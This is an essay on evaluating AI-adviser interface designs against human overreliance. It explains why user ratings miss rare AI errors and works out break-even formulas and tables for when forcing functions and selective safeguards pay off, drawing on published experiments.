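Suppose a team tests two interfaces for an AI adviser, and users prefer the one where they accept more wrong recommendations. Before choosing, the team needs to know how often the AI will be wrong in ordinary use, how serious each kind of mistake is, and whether people will use the safer design at all. The ratings mainly help answer the last question.

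### Why ratings miss rare errors

A safeguard against wrong advice inconveniences users on every decision but helps only when the advice is wrong. Suppose the 30-second wait from the 2021 meal experiment works as well as the forcing functions there did on average, and the AI is wrong on 5% of meals. Someone who judged 100 meals would spend 50 minutes waiting. On the five meals with wrong advice, they would find the right ingredient about one more time than with a simple design. They would notice every wait but might never learn that it had helped them avoid a mistake.

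Short trials make this worse. At the same 5% error rate, about 60% of people who make ten decisions will see no wrong recommendations (0.95^10). Their ratings can reflect the safeguard's inconvenience but not its benefit. Recruiting more people does not change that share, so large A/B tests, such as those OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update, can make an average rating very precise without making the raters any better informed.

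Even people who receive wrong advice often accept it without finding out it is wrong. They get an answer quickly and have no reason to give the interface a low rating.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The meal experiment can show how to weigh a safeguard's benefit against the good advice it causes people to reject. When the AI was wrong, as it was on a quarter of the meals, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% with forcing functions. Over all the meals, they found it 56% and 57% of the time, which implies about 72% and 67% when the AI was right. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right. If *q* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, forcing raises overall accuracy when

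19*q* > 5(1 − *q*),

or when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time.

This calculation is only an illustration based on averages. Buçinca and colleagues did not test the 5-point loss for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. Without that loss, forcing would help at any error rate. Because the published figures are rounded, the threshold could be anywhere from 16% to 25%. If an answer counts as correct only when the replacement ingredient is also right, forcing raises accuracy by 6 points when the AI's advice is wrong and lowers it by almost 5 when the advice is right, which raises the threshold to 44%. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way if the AI were more or less accurate.

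The same method shows when to drop the AI. People working without the AI found the right ingredient on 49% of the meals where it would have been wrong and about 40% of the meals where it would have been right. By these averages, people without the AI would do better than people using it with forcing functions if the AI were wrong more than about 55% of the time.

So far, every mistake counts the same and time is free. Suppose instead that a mistake costs *k* times as much when the AI's advice is wrong as when it is right, and that the extra time and effort per decision are worth *c*% of a right answer. Forcing is then worthwhile when

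*q* > (5 + *c*) / (19*k* + 5).

| Cost of a mistake on wrong advice | No time cost (*c* = 0) | *c* = 2 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on right advice (*k* = 1) | 21% | 29% | 42% |
| Five times as much (*k* = 5) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Ten times as much (*k* = 10) | 3% | 4% | 5% |

A 30-second wait corresponds to *c* = 2 if a right answer is worth 25 minutes of the user's time. How serious mistakes are changes the threshold much more than the wait does. With a tenfold difference in seriousness, forcing would be worthwhile for an AI that is right 94% of the time, even at the highest value of *c* in the table.

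The value of *k* can differ from one recommendation to the next, even within the same system. A doctor who accepts a wrong "clear" from an AI may miss a tumour, while one who rejects a correct "clear" orders an unnecessary follow-up. When the AI correctly reports a tumour, rejecting its advice is the dangerous mistake. A hospital might therefore add a forcing step only to scans the AI calls clear. *k* also depends on whose losses count, so a patient and a company selling the AI might choose different values. *Adjust for Trust* points out that a company selling an AI to clinicians may worry more about overreliance than underreliance because of its legal liability, and suggests giving the two different weights in a utility function.

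Time can matter as much as accuracy in an emergency room. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 316 people used a set of rules to choose medicines for fictional sick aliens. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice immediately were faster than those given other forms of help, but they also overrelied on the AI more. The researchers did not find this pattern without time pressure. A designer who tests an interface on unhurried volunteers may therefore misjudge how much time it saves and how much overreliance it causes in a busy workplace.

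### What ratings get right

Low ratings can reflect real burdens on users. People in the meal experiment found forcing functions more complex, and a designer cannot put a sensible value on *c* without asking users or watching them work. Low ratings may also signal that people will avoid a design. Buçinca and colleagues expected that fewer people might use systems with forcing functions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which argues for interventions to preserve human oversight of AI agents, acknowledges that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. There is little evidence of this dislike, but where users do dislike a safeguard, that limits what it can achieve, because people don't benefit from an aid they don't use.

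One way to allow for this is to multiply each design's benefit by the share of people who would use it. In the meal experiment, people found the right ingredient on 42% of meals without AI. The simple designs raised that by 14 percentage points, and forcing functions raised it by 15. If 90% of people would use a simple design, 80% would use one with forcing, and the rest would decide alone, the average gain would be about 12.6 points for the simple design and 12 for the one with forcing.

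| | Simple | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong on 25% of meals, all mistakes cost the same** | | |
| Benefit per 100 decisions, compared with no AI | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Benefit × adoption | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| **AI wrong on 10%, mistakes on those meals cost five times as much** | | |
| Benefit per 100 decisions, compared with no AI | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| Benefit × adoption | 7.7 | 10.9 |

In the first case, the more popular design does more good overall, and forcing would need at least 93% as many users to match it. In the second, forcing would do more good with only two-thirds as many users. If the AI were wrong on 25% of meals and those mistakes did five times as much harm, people would do better without the AI than with either design, and the more popular design would do more harm than forcing.

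The adoption rates here are invented, and real ones should come from records of use. A five-point rating of whether someone would like to use a system frequently can't be converted into a percentage of users. In an experiment in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), some of the AI's advice appeared only when people clicked a button. People high in Need for Cognition clicked it 52% of the time, and people low in it only 21%. Having to click once was enough to make the second group go without this advice most of the time, including advice that would have helped them.

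### Testing with known errors

To measure how people handle wrong advice, a trial has to include enough of it. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, each participant would need about 60 decisions to see three errors. A designer can instead plant errors or choose cases that the AI is known to get wrong. Cohen and colleagues selected questions so that the AI was wrong on four out of ten, without changing its answers. Real errors make a better test, because planted ones may be easier or harder to spot than those the AI actually makes. The designer can then weight participants' accuracy on right and wrong advice by the error rate expected in practice, as in the break-even calculation.

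If the AI makes many errors in a trial, people may also become warier than in ordinary use, especially if they learn the right answers as they go. In *Adjust for Trust*, where people were given the right answers this way, the more they trusted the AI, the more often they switched to its answer after first disagreeing. If frequent errors lower trust, the trial will underestimate how much people over-rely on a system that seldom fails. Testing two groups with different AI error rates would show how large this effect is.

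The results need to include how often people follow right and wrong advice, as well as ratings and overall accuracy. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, students who saw written explanations agreed with 84% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities agreed with 76% and corrected 38%. Judged only by overall accuracy, which was 57% with explanations and 61% with probabilities, the designs would have seemed nearly interchangeable. With 20 students per design, none of these differences was statistically significant, so a designer would want to test them in a larger trial before choosing.

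Averages can also hide which users are at risk. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers often measure reliance without relating it to task difficulty or user expertise. A design might look safe on average because experts catch most errors on easy cases, even though novices follow nearly all the wrong advice on hard ones.

### Asking again once outcomes are known

Users can take errors into account only if they learn about them. At the end of a trial, researchers could show participants which recommendations were wrong and which of those they had accepted, then ask for their ratings again. Claude users who regretted acting on its scripts gave lower ratings, which suggests that opinions can change when people see the consequences.

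Ratings can be an unreliable guide to performance even when people know the outcome, and high trust can still be a warning sign. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* saw the right answer every time, yet their trust correlated only 0.35 with the AI's accuracy over the previous five decisions. In cases where their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

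In many jobs, people learn the outcome of a decision late or never. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Later ratings would therefore reflect only the mistakes people had discovered, so they cannot replace a trial with known errors.

### Putting both measures into one score

Some designers may want a single score that combines preference and performance. In a 1999 experiment on displays for monitoring air-defence engagements, people performed best with one of three prototypes but did not prefer it. The researchers combined the two measures using the Brown–Gibson model, a formula for decisions with several criteria, and one of the other prototypes got the best combined score.

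A simple version of such a score is

score = *w* × performance + (1 − *w*) × preference,

where *w* is the weight given to performance. Suppose three displays have the following invented values, scaled so that each row adds up to 1.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Preference | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Score with *w* = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
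| Score with *w* = 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Display B scores higher unless performance gets more than about 83% of the weight. The formula makes the choice explicit but gives no basis for choosing the weight, so people who disagree about the displays can disagree about *w* instead. It also allows high ratings to offset any number of dangerous mistakes, which makes it questionable for choosing an air-defence display.

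A designer can avoid this by setting a minimum standard for how accurate people are when the AI's advice is wrong, then using ratings to choose among the designs that meet it. Another option is to measure benefits and drawbacks in the same units, as the break-even formula does with time and mistakes. People can still dispute the formula's weights, but the weights refer to things they can estimate, such as how long a decision takes or how much harm a missed diagnosis does.

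### Using safeguards only where they are likely to help

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues proposed using forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they would probably improve the decision. This would save time and reduce the loss of good advice. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a warning system flags 100 recommendations, including 40 of the wrong ones. The averages from the meal experiment give the following results.

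| | Forcing on all 1,000 | Forcing on the 100 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers gained on wrong advice | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Right answers lost on right advice | 47.5 | 3.0 |
| Net change | −38.0 | +4.6 |

Forcing helps on the flagged cases because the AI is wrong on 40% of them, well above the 21% threshold. Limiting forcing to these cases keeps most of the benefit and interrupts people a tenth as often, so users would also have less to complain about. However, a warning system this good is hard to build.

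The 2024 experiments by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested a related idea, varying the kind of help from one question to the next. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. They got either no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

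The researchers decided which help to give using offline reinforcement learning, which learns a rule for choosing actions from data already collected. They recorded the answers of 142 people who got varying kinds of help, and sorted the questions into 64 situations by topic, the person's knowledge and Need for Cognition, and whether the AI was right. To maximise accuracy, the method in effect estimated how often people answered correctly with each kind of help in each situation, then chose the kind with the highest rate.

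In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this policy led to significantly more correct decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, people high in Need for Cognition were right 75% of the time under the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people low in Need for Cognition were right 77% of the time under the policy, compared with 73% for the AI.

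These results are weak evidence of how well a real system would do, because the policy used information no real system has, namely whether the AI was right. It worked largely by withholding advice when the AI was wrong. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, a system with that information could have recommended the other set instead. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that using this information was unrealistic.

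The ratings are more encouraging. In the first experiment, people high in Need for Cognition trusted the AI significantly more with the accuracy policy than when they always saw its advice. In the second, neither trust nor enjoyment differed significantly between policies. Withholding wrong advice makes the advice people see more accurate, so any extra trust may be deserved. This kind of safeguard also takes no extra effort from the user.

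Other researchers have worked with more realistic information. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* describes an experiment by Noti and Chen, who trained a model on earlier decisions to predict when the AI was more likely to be right than the person. Showing advice only in those cases improved people's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on their visual puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Nobody used such a system, and it could fail badly on their logic questions, where the AI often gave wrong answers a very high probability.

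A system can also intervene when the user seems likely to accept advice too easily. In *Adjust for Trust*, whenever people rated their trust above 8 out of 10, the system gave reasons why its next recommendation might be wrong. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, both for laypeople answering science questions and for doctors making diagnoses. Giving reasons with every recommendation helped less, and in one version of the science task, people with high trust did worse than if they had seen none. On the science questions, forcing a 10-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance.

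The interventions may have changed who reported high trust, so the people in those moments may not be fully comparable between groups. Across all cases where people initially disagreed with the AI, the improvements were smaller but appeared in almost every setting. The system had to ask people about their trust every time, which makes it harder to use in practice. The researchers tried five ways to estimate trust from earlier decisions, but none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. High trust is also no reason to interrupt someone if the AI is much more accurate than they are.

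A safeguard applied only to some decisions can also affect others. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four topics. Participants could click to see a language model's answer. In one group, participants who had outscored the model on a topic in a short quiz were reminded of both scores and had to click again to see its answers on that topic. This group requested the model's answers less often than the other group, with no significant difference in accuracy. It also requested fewer answers on biology questions, where nobody had to click twice. The reminders may have led people to conclude that the model was worse in general, or that they themselves were better.

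Collins and colleagues present the drop in requests as a reduction in overreliance, but they did not measure whether people followed fewer wrong answers. If the model had been much better than its users at biology, asking it less often could have led them to answer fewer questions correctly.

Withholding advice in some cases can instead increase overreliance when advice is shown. Among participants treating sick aliens without time pressure, those who saw advice only some of the time overrelied on it more than those who always saw it. A warning system that removes most of the AI's errors could therefore make people more likely to accept the ones it misses. A designer who adds safeguards to some cases also needs to measure reliance in the others.
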